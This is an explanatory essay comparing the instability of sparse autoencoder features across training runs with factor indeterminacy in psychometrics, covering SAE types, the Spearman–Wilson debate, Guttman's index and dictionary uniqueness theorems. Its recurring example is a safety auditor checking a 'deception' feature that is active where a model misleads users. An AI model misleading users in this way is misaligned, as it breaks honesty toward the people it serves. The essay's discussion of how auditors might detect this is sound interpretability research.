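# Replicating interpretability features across training runs: lessons from factor analysis

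## Sparse dictionary features and psychological factors

A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to reconstruct those activations from a few active units in a large set. Each unit of the trained SAE is called a feature. An active feature adds a fixed direction, its decoder vector, to the reconstruction, and the decoder vectors from one training run form that run's dictionary. People read the passages on which a feature is active and label it, for example, "legal citations" or "percent signs". The method is appealing because many features have one plain description, whereas single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

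Safety auditors could use such labels. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, recall the early hope that researchers could list every feature in a model and so check, for instance, that it will never lie. Suppose an auditor trains an SAE, finds a feature that is active where the model misleads a user, and labels it "deception". The auditor then trains a second SAE on the same activations with a different seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights, and finds no feature like it. The second run may have missed something that is in the model or split the same activity among several features, or the "deception" feature may have been an accident of the first run.

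Even a feature with an accurate description can lack a counterpart in another run. Paulo and Belrose compared two runs on Pythia 160M, a small open language model, and found a feature in one run for abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations. Its description predicted well where it was active, scoring 0.865 out of 1. The feature that their procedure paired with it in the other run was active on short strings of characters inside longer words. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.10, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. On the larger Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features had a counterpart in the other run.

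The features that fail to replicate can also be the ones that matter most to the model's output. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In models whose activations vary mostly along a single direction, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no match in a separate run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. In the study's two Gemma 2 models, however, around nine in ten of the top features had a match.

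Psychologists have argued about a similar problem for a century. Charles Spearman held that a single general factor, g, underlies people's scores on all sorts of mental tests. When the statistician Edwin Wilson reviewed Spearman's 1927 book, he objected that more than one set of scores could serve as g. In *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, Peeters (2026) treats this objection as the start of a debate that psychologists never settled. They later disagreed about when factors from two studies count as the same, and whether a factor that keeps turning up is real. How much this history helps with SAE features depends on how much of their mathematics SAEs and factor analysis share.

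### The factor model

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many observed variables by a few unobserved ones. In Peeters's notation the model is

x = Λξ + ε

Here x is one person's scores on p tests, each rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The vector ξ contains that person's factor scores, which are their values on m common factors, where m is smaller than p. The p × m matrix Λ contains the loadings, and its entry in row j and column k is the weight of factor k on test j. The vector ε contains p unique factors, one for the part of each test score that the common factors don't explain, including measurement error. The unique factors are independent of the common factors and, in the standard version, of each other. The correlation matrix of the tests is then ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ, where Φ contains the correlations among the common factors and Ψ contains the variances of the unique factors.

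Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, correlated six measures of school performance: classics, French, English, mathematics, pitch discrimination and music. With one factor, Λ is a single column, and a fit to these data gives loadings of 0.958, 0.882, 0.803, 0.750, 0.673 and 0.646. Under a one-factor model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. This product is 0.62 for classics and music, where the observed correlation was 0.63, and 0.50 for mathematics and pitch, where it was 0.45, so the fit is good but not exact. The unique factor accounts for 1 − 0.646², or 58%, of the variance in music but only 8% of that in classics. A child one standard deviation above average on the factor has an expected music score of 0.65. If the child scores 0.20, the remaining −0.45 is that child's unique factor for music.

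### The SAE equations

An SAE has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The vector h is the model's activation on one token, a list of d numbers. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix U with F rows, one for each feature, and adds F offsets, b. The function σ then sets most of the results to zero, including all the negative ones, to give z, the F feature activations. The decoder matrix D has d rows and F columns. Its columns are the decoder vectors, which usually have length 1. The vector c is a constant offset, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training adjusts U, b, D and c to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small, and some designs add a penalty on z.

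Take an activation with four dimensions, a dictionary of eight features, and c = 0. On some token three features are active:

- feature 1, with decoder vector (1, 0, 0, 0) and activation 2;
- feature 2, with decoder vector (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) and activation 5;
- feature 3, with decoder vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and activation 2.

Multiplying each vector by its activation and adding the results gives ĥ = (3, 4, 5, 1). If the true activation was (3.1, 3.9, 5.0, 1.2), the squared error is 0.06. Real dictionaries are far larger. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, mainly studied dictionaries of 16,384 features for the language model GPT-2, with 64 active on each token.

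The main types of SAE differ in how they keep z sparse. A ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and adds a term proportional to the sum of the feature activations to the training loss. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK selects the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so k is only the average per token and a complicated token can use more features than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, keeps only values above it, and penalises the number of active features.

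Whether a feature recurs across training runs can depend on the type of sparse autoencoder (SAE). For GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that all of the 50 most important features recurred across seeds with ReLU and an L1 penalty, but only 5.5% did with TopK, 11.5% with JumpReLU and 17.5% with BatchTopK. They trace the gap to the direction along which GPT-2's activations vary most. An SAE can reconstruct that direction with one well-aligned feature, or with several poorly aligned features whose components in other directions cancel. The second solution needs larger activations, which L1 penalizes but TopK does not. When they added the L1 penalty to TopK training, the share of top features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with hardly any change in sparsity or reconstruction error. On Gemma-2-2B, where that direction is less dominant, the recurrence rates of the four types were much closer,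 ranging from 72.5% to 97%.

### What corresponds to what

Factor models and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) both write an observed vector as a weighted sum of fixed directions plus a remainder. Peeters notes that the factor model can be considered a linear autoencoder, and Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, interpret the learned representations of neural networks as analogous to latent factors. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) equates the columns of the SAE's decoder with feature directions and the entries of z with feature activations. The terms of the two models correspond as follows.

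| Factor analysis | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|
| Person | Token |
| Test | One dimension of the activation |
| Factor | Feature |
| Column of loadings in Λ | Decoder vector, a column of D |
| Factor score, an entry of ξ | Feature activation, an entry of z |
| Unique factors ε | Reconstruction error h − ĥ |

The pairing is useful mostly because of its fourth row. A factor's loadings and a feature's decoder vector are both lists of weights on the observed variables, so a method for comparing loadings across two studies can at least be tried on decoder vectors.

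### Where the correspondence breaks

Factor analysis uses fewer factors than variables, whereas an SAE normally uses more features than dimensions. An ordinary autoencoder is closer to factor analysis because it squeezes the data through a few dimensions, and *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) compares it to principal component analysis for this reason. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that conventional factor analysis can return at most as many directions as there are dimensions. Researchers want more than that because they suspect that networks store more features than they have dimensions, along overlapping directions. However, a dictionary with more vectors than dimensions can represent the same activation in many ways, and sparsity is the only criterion for choosing among them. The researcher also sets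 the number of features in advance, so the fact that developers have trained SAEs with 16 million features on GPT-4 does not show that GPT-4 has that many.

The contrast in numbers is a little less stark than it looks, because the factor model has m + p unobserved variables for p tests if the unique factors are counted too. This surplus causes factor indeterminacy, which means that the data do not determine people's factor scores even when every loading is known.

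Factor analysis and SAEs also handle unexplained variance differently. In factor analysis, each test has its own noise term with its own variance, so the common factors have to explain only what the tests share. An SAE has no such terms and minimises total squared error, so a direction with huge variance dominates the total. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations, but when they set aside the single largest direction, 33% of the remaining variance was unexplained. Psychologists can avoid part of this problem by standardising the tests first. The SAE's error also does not behave like independent noise, since earlier work that Delisle and Tan cite found that much of it is linearly predictable from the activation itself.

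Factor scores and feature activations are also distributed differently. Everyone has a score on g, which can be above or below average, whereas a feature's activation is never negative and is zero on nearly every token. An SAE therefore often needs two features to represent the two ends of what a psychologist would treat as one factor. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites evidence that trained dictionaries contain many such opposed pairs.

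The encoder is the largest practical difference between SAEs and factor analysis. A psychologist estimates factor scores after fitting the model, and the true scores stay unobserved. An SAE's encoder is a formula, so anyone with the trained encoder can compute the feature activations exactly for any token. Uncertainty about activations arises only between runs, because each run trains its own encoder. Nelson and colleagues proved that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well and still activate different features on the same inputs, so the activations may not replicate even if the dictionary replicates perfectly.

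The factor model assumes that the factors ξ, together with the error terms ε, generated the scores. In interpretability, a feature is usually just an element of a learned dictionary, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) contrasts this with methods that presuppose true underlying factors. Computing a feature's value exactly does not show that the feature helped produce the data. An auditor who treats the "deception" feature as a cause of the model's behaviour is therefore making a claim that SAE training alone does not establish.

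### Four kinds of repetition

"The feature replicated" can mean at least four things, depending on what the researcher changed.

The narrowest change between training runs is a new seed on the same data. Paulo and Belrose trained both of their Pythia SAEs on the same tokens in the same order and changed only the starting weights. In psychology, the equivalent would be rerunning the same factor analysis software on the same children's scores from a different starting point.

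With new data, the researcher trains on other text, or on more or less of it. This corresponds to testing new people.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that features change with the size of the dictionary. Changing the dictionary size resembles extracting seven factors where an earlier study extracted five.

A new model changes more than the other three. The tokens can stay the same, but every activation dimension is different, as if the same people had taken an entirely different set of tests. Decoder vectors from the two models are in different spaces, so the cosine between them is meaningless, and researchers have to compare the features another way, such as by the tokens on which they are active.

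When psychologists ask whether a factor replicates, they mostly mean in a new sample of people. They worry that a few hundred schoolchildren, or schoolchildren from one country, gave a correlation matrix that others would not. They worry much less about the software, since two analysts who fit the same small model to the same correlations will normally get the same result. The debate about SAEs, by contrast, is mostly about whether features replicate across random seeds. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, describe the field's hope for a unique and complete set of features and call for routine measurement of consistency across runs. SAE training sets contain billions of tokens, so an unlucky sample seems a smaller danger than an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) that stops in a different place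 each time. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the loss having many local optima, with the starting weights influencing which one a run reaches.

A seed test therefore examines the optimiser but not the sample, so a feature that returns under every seed may still depend on the particular text that all the runs shared. The opposite mistake is to vary something else but keep the seed fixed. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had initialised every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection with the same seed, and they suspect that this partly explains an earlier success in matching features between neighbouring layers of those models.

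In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove that, as the data grow, an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will approach the same features as one trained on all of it, provided that both runs have the same objective and three conditions hold. The sample must represent the population, training must come close to the best solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same features. If only the seed changes, both runs use the same data, so a feature that disappears between seeds points to a failure of the second or third condition.

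Sampling is also a problem. Ghosh and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with small amounts of data and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2% of features had a strict match in the reference. With 50 million, 29% did, although reconstruction was already close to that of the reference.

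## Factor indeterminacy: many factors fit the same data

A factor model can fit a set of test scores perfectly and still leave open what its factors are. One reason is rotational indeterminacy, which means that different tables of loadings imply the same correlations among the tests. Factor indeterminacy is a separate problem, in which people's factor scores are not uniquely determined even after the rotation is settled. In *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's* (1994), the psychometrician James Steiger complains that writers committed to the factor model usually leave out at least one of its indeterminacy problems, or describe them in misleading clichés.

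### Rotating the loadings

Take m uncorrelated factors, so that the correlation matrix of the tests is ΛΛᵀ + Ψ. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the factors without stretching them, so that QQᵀ = I. If ΛQ replaces Λ, then

(ΛQ)(ΛQ)ᵀ = ΛQQᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ

and the implied correlations are exactly what they were. The factor scores change from ξ to Qᵀξ, but ΛQQᵀξ = Λξ, so the part of each test score that the factors explain stays the same too. More data cannot help, because both versions predict the same data.

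Suppose a psychologist gives three vocabulary tests and three arithmetic tests. The vocabulary tests load 0.8 on factor 1 and 0 on factor 2, and the arithmetic tests do the reverse. After a 45-degree rotation with one sign reversed, the vocabulary tests load 0.57 on both factors, while the arithmetic tests load 0.57 on the first and −0.57 on the second. Both sets of loadings imply a correlation of 0.64 between tests of the same kind and 0 between tests of different kinds. But the psychologist would interpret the original factors as verbal ability and numerical ability, and the rotated ones as general ability and being better with words than with numbers.

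The American psychologist Louis Thurstone chose among rotations by looking for "simple structure", in which each test loads on only a few factors. Here that rule selects the verbal and numerical abilities. Computers later made such rotations routine, and Steiger suspects that in the process researchers overlooked the important question of why anyone should expect most systems of variables to have simple structure.

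A single factor can't be rotated, and only its sign is arbitrary. Spearman's g therefore has no rotation problem, but it is still subject to the indeterminacy that Wilson found, in which many different factors fit the same data.

### What the loadings leave open

Even if the psychologist knows every loading exactly, each person has m + p unknown factor values and only p test scores. Spearman's six school measures, for example, give six equations in seven unknowns for each child. Peeters traces this argument to Wilson and puts it in terms of dimensions. The p tests span p dimensions, too few to contain m + p separate factors.

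The model also requires that, across people, each common factor have variance 1 and be uncorrelated with the unique factors, so counting unknowns is not enough to prove indeterminacy. These constraints rule out most candidates, but infinitely many remain, and there is a procedure for constructing them.

Begin with ξ̂, the best linear estimate of a factor from the tests. The share of the factor's variance that the tests predict is R², the squared multiple correlation, and ξ̂ has variance R². A factor needs variance 1, so add a variable τ with variance 1 − R² that is uncorrelated with every test:

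ξ′ = ξ̂ + τ

The unique factors are then whatever is left over, ε′ = x − Λξ′. With one factor, the result satisfies every assumption of the model and reproduces every test score exactly. With several factors, the construction is the same, except that the added parts must also have the right correlations with each other. τ takes nothing from the tests and could come from a random number generator.

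Suppose a child scores exactly average on three tests, each with a loading of 0.6. The estimate ξ̂ is 0, and τ has a standard deviation of 0.61. The child's three scores are consistent with a valid version of the factor that puts the child at +1.2, with a unique factor of −0.72 on each test, and with another that puts the child at −1.2, with unique factors of +0.72.

Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, works through an example of four tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on a single ability factor. The tests determine about 74% of the factor's variance, and the other 26% comes from an arbitrary component, τ. If τ follows a bell curve, ability looks symmetrically distributed. If τ is heavily skewed, a small group of people appears to have exceptionally high ability, with no matching group at the bottom, even though the test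 scores are the same.

Johnson proves that no weighted sum of the tests can be a common factor, so we cannot drop τ and call ξ̂ the factor. With one factor and p tests, the model requires p + 1 mutually uncorrelated variables, but at most p weighted sums of p tests can be mutually uncorrelated. Any variable that satisfies the model must therefore contain something from outside the tests. The estimate ξ̂ also has too little variance to be the factor, and it is correlated with the residuals it leaves.

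Steiger stresses that this is not a sampling problem. The construction uses the true correlations in the whole population, so testing another million children would give more precise estimates of the loadings but would not constrain τ any further.

### Guttman's index

How different can two valid versions of a factor be? In 1955 the psychometrician Louis Guttman gave a numerical answer. Take ξ̂ + τ and ξ̂ − τ. Both satisfy the model, and τ is uncorrelated with ξ̂, so the correlation between them is

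R² − (1 − R²) = 2R² − 1

No two valid versions can correlate less than this. For one factor and p tests with equal loadings λ,

R² = pλ² / (1 + (p − 1)λ²)

With loadings of 0.6, the numbers come out as follows.

| Tests | R² | Correlation of ξ̂ with the factor | Lowest correlation between two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
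| 60 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The last two columns can give very different impressions of the same tests. Two versions of a factor may be only weakly correlated with each other even when the estimate correlates 0.79 with the factor. Peeters pictures the valid versions as a cone around the estimate ξ̂. When R² is 0.5, each version lies at 45 degrees to the estimate, so versions on opposite sides of the cone are at 90 degrees to each other and are therefore uncorrelated. When R² is below 0.5, they can be negatively correlated. For example, three tests with loadings of 0.4 allow a correlation of −0.27.

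The index describes the worst case, in which the arbitrary parts of two versions are exact opposites. If those parts are uncorrelated, the versions have a correlation of R², which is 0.63 for the three tests with loadings of 0.6.

*How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* (2023) sets a minimum of 50% for the variance that estimated scores should share with their factor, and calls 80% or 90% more reasonable. The 50% minimum is very lax, because a factor can meet it and still have two uncorrelated versions that fit the data equally well. If every test has a loading of 0.6, it takes 8 tests to reach 80% and 16 to reach 90%.

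Spearman's school data determine g fairly well. The six loadings of the fitted model give an R² of 0.95, so two versions of g correlate at least 0.90. Much of this is due to classics, which has a loading of 0.958. Without it, the minimum correlation falls to 0.78. A test with a loading of exactly 1 would remove the indeterminacy, but it would have no unique factor, so it would be the factor itself. *Conditions for factor (in)determinacy in factor analysis* derives general conditions under which a finite set of tests can determine a factor, including cases of zero unique variance.

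Peeters argues that indeterminacy matters even to researchers who never compute factor scores. Psychologists name a factor by looking at which tests load on it, and all the valid versions of a factor have the same loadings. Two versions that correlate 0.26 would therefore get the same name.

### The dispute

Wilson tried to explain the problem to Spearman at a dinner at Harvard around the time of the 1928 review. By one account, neither Spearman nor the other guests could follow the argument. Wilson kept making it in letters and papers for more than a decade, while Spearman defended the uniqueness of g in print. Pat and Sandy Lovie, who wrote a history of the exchange in 1995, interpret it differently, so the dinner story is not reliable evidence of how much Spearman understood.

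In the 1930s, as Peeters recounts, the mathematician H. T. H. Piaggio split g into a determinate part and an indeterminate part. He showed how to build rival versions of g by varying the indeterminate part, and proved that this part vanishes as the number of tests grows to infinity. Spearman's side could then reply that g is unique in the limit and that a finite set of tests only approximates it.

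Psychologists then largely forgot about factor indeterminacy. *Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930's and the 1970's Some Interesting Parallels* (Steiger, 1979) found that the early debate was lost while analysis with several factors was becoming popular, and that writers in the 1970s were repeating many of its arguments. Guttman extended the earlier results to correlated factors in 1955, but the debate didn't really revive until the early 1970s, with Peter Schönemann.

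Schönemann averaged Guttman's index over all m + p factors, common and unique. If the factors are uncorrelated, this average is (p − m)/(p + m), whatever the loadings. This follows from Wilson's count, because the tests have p dimensions and the R² values of the m + p factors must therefore add up to p. With three tests and one common factor, the average is 0.5. If all three loadings are 0.6, the index is 0.26 for the common factor and 0.58 for each unique factor. Better loadings that make the common factor more determinate therefore make the unique factors less determinate on average.

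In *The Measurement of Factor Indeterminacy*, McDonald (1974) rejected Guttman's index. McDonald argued that a factor is a single, uniquely defined but unobservable variable, and that only its numerical values are indeterminate. On this view, asking how two rival versions of a factor correlate makes little sense, because at most one of them is the factor. McDonald wanted to return to the older measures of indeterminacy, which lead to no disturbing conclusions about the model. Bert Green and Stanley Mulaik joined the argument in 1976.

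Defenders of factor analysis also took up Piaggio's limit. They treated the tests in hand as a sample from an infinite domain of possible tests that all measure the same factors, and argued that the whole domain would determine those factors. Steiger objects that nobody has said how to define such a domain without circularity. The analyst has to assume that unwritten tests will fit the same model as the present ones. In 1990 Mulaik proposed a more practical version, in which researchers add tests over a series of studies and check whether the earlier factors hold up. Steiger replies that the factor is then only as determinate as the largest study makes it. If the earlier factors do not hold up, the analyst can always blame the choice of tests, the population or bad luck in sampling.

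I think Steiger wins this exchange on the narrow point.

No study reaches the limit at which factor scores become determinate, but a large set of tests can make them nearly determinate, as the table shows.

In the 1980s the statistician David Bartholomew tried to show that indeterminacy was not a real problem. According to Peeters, he argued that psychometricians had treated a factor score as a fixed unknown when it is a random variable. Once the test scores are known, the factor score has a posterior distribution, a spread of values with different probabilities, and indeterminacy just means that this spread has some width. For the child with three average scores, the 95% interval runs from about −1.2 to 1.2. On this view, the analyst only needs to report that interval.

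Michael Maraun opposed this reading in 1996, in the lead article of a special issue of *Multivariate Behavioral Research*. He argued that a common factor only has to satisfy the model's equations, which infinitely many variables do, and that Bartholomew's single variable with an uncertain value comes from ideas about factors that are not in the equations. The commentaries were sharply divided. One defence was that the objection goes too far, because it would also rule out item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised exams. Peeters agrees with Bartholomew that analysts should report the uncertainty, but sides with Maraun on the main issue, because the centre of the posterior distribution is ξ̂, which does not satisfy the model.

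Everyone in this debate accepts that the variance of Bartholomew's posterior distribution is 1 − R², the same as the variance of the arbitrary part τ. They disagree about whether anything outside the equations picks out one variable as the factor. If each child has some definite property that causes the test scores, McDonald and Bartholomew are right to speak of one factor with unknown values, and R² measures how well the scores predict it. But psychologists often use factor analysis to find out whether such a property exists, in which case they cannot assume that it does to make the factor unique.

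The 1996 exchange did not stop researchers from forgetting about factor indeterminacy. In *Better late than never*, a tribute to Schönemann, the psychologist Moritz Heene recalls that he first read about it in 2005, when he was copying an article from the journal's 1996 volume and turned the page.

### When the number of variables grows

Peeters proves a general version of Piaggio's result. As the number of observed variables grows without bound and the number of factors stays fixed, 1 − R² goes to zero for every factor, provided that each factor loads on a fixed fraction of the variables and its nonzero loadings, weighted by the precision of the variables, do not shrink towards zero. The cone of valid versions then closes around ξ̂, and Bartholomew's posterior distribution shrinks to a point. Neither result requires normally distributed data. Under the theorem's assumptions, no finite number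 of variables is enough for complete determinacy.

The loadings can be weak as long as there are many of them. With 1,000 variables that each load only 0.2 on a single factor, R² is 0.98 and any two versions of the factor correlate at least 0.95. Peeters concludes that the factor model may not suit traditional questionnaires, but does suit data such as high-resolution images, where thousands of variables are easy to collect. Steiger's complaint about imaginary tests is weaker for such data, because the variables already exist and the analyst can calculate R² from them. The theorem still assumes that the factor model describes the data.

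Forcing most loadings to zero reduces determinacy, because fewer variables then carry information about each factor. Peeters prefers to estimate dense loadings and then rotate them to be approximately sparse, which makes them easier to interpret without reducing determinacy.

### What carries over to sparse autoencoders

Rotational indeterminacy mostly disappears in an SAE. Rotating the decoder vectors and counter-rotating the feature activations would leave the reconstruction unchanged, just as in factor analysis. But the rotated activations would generally include negative values and be nonzero on almost every token, which the SAE does not allow. Thurstone's rule and the SAE's both favour simplicity, but Thurstone's favours few factors per test, while the SAE's favours few active features per token. Steiger's question about simple structure also applies to SAEs, because we still need a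 reason to expect a language model's activations to be sparse in this sense.

Factor indeterminacy does not affect a feature's activation within one run, because the encoder computes it exactly. In this respect a feature is closer to what Steiger calls a component, a variable that the analyst calculates from the tests, than to a common factor. Components have exact scores, but their residuals are no longer uncorrelated. Indeterminacy returns only when someone treats the feature's activation as a measurement of something else, such as a hidden state of the model that the word "deception" is supposed to name.

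Agreement between runs does not resolve factor indeterminacy. Two psychologists who analyse the same three tests will calculate the same ξ̂ for every child, although valid versions of the factor can correlate as little as 0.26. Their agreement shows only that the calculation is reproducible, and they would agree just as closely if R² were 0.3. Similarly, an auditor who finds the same "deception" feature in ten runs has a reproducible reading but still needs other evidence about what it measures.

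An auditor cannot rely on Peeters's theorem instead, because it needs many variables per factor. Although a large language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, an SAE has even more features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this surplus of features essential to the method, and warns against thinking that an SAE reveals "the" unique feature basis. An auditor also cannot add dimensions to the model under study the way a psychologist can write more tests.

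A rough calculation shows how far SAEs are from the favourable case. The smallest GPT-2 has 768-dimensional activations. Suppose that 16,384 uncorrelated features generated them. By the counting argument behind Schönemann's average, the features' R² values could sum to at most 768, for an average of at most 0.047. A linear estimate would therefore capture less than 5% of a feature's variance on average, and the average of Guttman's index would be at most about −0.91. Real features are not exactly uncorrelated, and an SAE's encoder is not linear, but the calculation still shows that correlations alone cannot recover so many features from so few dimensions.

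The difficulty remains even if the dictionary is known. Suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three decoder vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. Any mixture of these two solutions also works, such as feature activations of 1.5, 2 and 2.5. All of these solutions are nonnegative and have zero reconstruction error, so the error can't be used to choose among them. This is close to Wilson's problem, because there are more unknown feature activations than equations. When the dictionary is also unknown, there is even more freedom. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that many pairs of dictionaries and feature activations can give the same reconstruction, and that even without noise, the true dictionary can be recovered only under strong assumptions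 about structure.

For SAEs the main such assumption is sparsity, which in this example favours the solution with one active feature. Whether sparsity is enough depends on both the dictionary and the process that generates the activations, as *Position* points out. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds full recovery when the true features are extremely sparse and do not overlap, and only partial recovery otherwise. Even a unique sparsest solution is of little use if the encoder cannot find it. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the nearly linear encoders in most SAEs are too simple to learn the usual solutions to this problem, which are the only ones with a practical theory of uniqueness.

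## When sparsity makes a dictionary unique

Thurstone's simple structure is sparsity in the loadings, whereas an SAE has sparse activations and decoder vectors that can have nonzero entries in every dimension. Either kind of sparsity can single out one solution among those that fit the data equally well, but under quite different conditions.

### Simple structure

Henry Kaiser's varimax rotation rule, published in 1958, expresses Thurstone's idea as a formula. It selects the rotation that maximises the variance of the squared loadings within each column, so a column scores well if it has a few large loadings and many near zero.

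In the earlier example, three vocabulary tests and three arithmetic tests have loadings of 0.8 or 0. Each column has three squared loadings of 0.64 and three of 0, so its variance is 0.1024. After the 45-degree rotation, every squared loading is 0.32 and the variance is 0. After a rotation by any angle θ, the two columns' variances add up to 0.1024 × (1 + cos 4θ). The sum is largest at the original position and at every quarter turn from it, and quarter turns change only the order and signs of the factors.

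Varimax returns a rotation for any table of loadings, even one with no simple structure. Researchers who want more zeros than rotation can produce must force some loadings to zero. Bottazzi Schenone, Iannaccio and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis* that the factors may then explain less of the variance the tests share.

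For decades, no one had proved that varimax finds the right factors. Moran and Aragam credit Karl Rohe and Muzhe Zeng with a proof in 2023, for factors whose scores have a particular heavy-tailed distribution. The distribution matters because, among independent factors, only normally distributed ones with equal variance look the same after every rotation. Suppose two independent factors are each zero for 90% of people. After a 45-degree rotation, each new factor is nonzero for 19% of people, so the original pair can be recognised as sparser. Varimax can therefore succeed because the factor scores are sparse, and SAEs rely on the same kind of sparsity.

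### When sparse loadings are enough

Zeros in the loadings can also identify a factor model without information from the distribution of the scores. *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (Sturma, Kranzlmüller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a textbook example of five variables: population, schooling, employment, services and housing. One factor affects all of them except schooling, and the other affects only schooling, services and housing.

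Population and employment depend only on the first factor, so the covariance of each with services is the product of two loadings on that factor. If the first factor's loadings are 0.9 for population, 0.8 for employment and 0.5 for services, the three covariances are:

- population and employment, 0.72;
- population and services, 0.45;
- employment and services, 0.40.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.81, the square of population's loading. The analyst can then divide 0.72 by 0.9 to get employment's loading, and find the remaining loadings the same way until only the sign of each column is arbitrary.

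Most patterns of zeros do not work this well. In *Matching-Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis*, a talk on the same research, Sturma counted 562 patterns with up to seven variables and three factors that have enough zeros to rule out rotation. Only 174 of them determine the loadings for almost all values. In the others, the data do not determine how much of each variable's variance is noise, and different answers lead to different loadings. In 1939, Wilson and Jane Worcester had already found a case with six tests and three factors in which two separate sets of loadings reproduce the same correlations, even after the rotation is fixed. Each factor must also have at least three nonzero loadings.

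These results assume that the analyst knows where the zeros are. Moran and Aragam describe an alternative in which each factor has at least two "anchor" variables that depend on no other factor, and the analyst can find the anchors from the covariances. An SAE dictionary cannot meet this condition because it has too many features. One with 16,384 features would need at least 32,768 anchor dimensions, and the smallest GPT-2 has 768.

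### The spark condition

For sparse activations, the central requirement is the spark condition. Call a list of activations k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero. A dictionary D satisfies the condition at level k if

Dz = Dz′ implies z = z′

for all k-sparse z and z′. In other words, two different k-sparse sets of activations never give the same reconstruction. The difference between two k-sparse lists has at most 2k nonzero entries, so an equivalent requirement is that every set of 2k decoder vectors be linearly independent, meaning that no vector in the set is a weighted sum of the others.

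The earlier dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) satisfies the condition at k = 1 because no vector is a multiple of another. It fails at k = 2 because the activation (3, 4) has both a one-feature and a two-feature solution.

The dimension d must be at least 2k, because 2k vectors can't be linearly independent in fewer dimensions. GPT-2 meets this requirement with 64 active features, since 128 is far below its 768 dimensions. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals*, show that a randomly drawn dictionary of the right shape satisfies the condition with probability 1. But checking whether a particular dictionary satisfies it is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in general.

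Trained dictionaries are not random, either. If the vectors in one of the opposed pairs that Nelson and colleagues mention are exactly opposite, they violate the spark condition even at k = 1, because an activation of 2 on one vector gives the same result as an activation of −2 on the other. SAEs avoid this ambiguity because their activations can't be negative, but the standard theorem allows negative activations.

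### The uniqueness theorem

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the spark condition and enough data make the whole dictionary unique. Suppose that a true dictionary of F vectors satisfies the condition and generates every sample from at most k of them. Write C(F, k) for the number of ways to choose k features out of F. Then there are

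n = k · C(F, k)²

sets of k-sparse activations with the following property. Any other dictionary of F vectors that reconstructs all n resulting samples exactly, using at most k features for each, must contain the same vectors, apart from their order and scale. The activations must match in the same way.

The proof starts with k · C(F, k) samples for each possible set of k features. A rival dictionary also has C(F, k) possible sets, so at least k of those samples must use the same rival set. These k samples show that the true set and the rival set span the same k-dimensional space. This holds for every set, and together the spaces determine the individual vectors. With k = 2, for example, the plane of features 1 and 2 meets the plane of features 1 and 3 only along the direction of feature 1, so a rival dictionary must also contain that direction.

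*Position* adapts the theorem to SAEs but requires both dictionaries to satisfy the spark condition, whereas Hillar and Sommer required it only of the true dictionary. Song and colleagues argue that a TopK SAE suits the theorem well because it enforces exact k-sparsity and its training pushes the reconstruction error towards zero.

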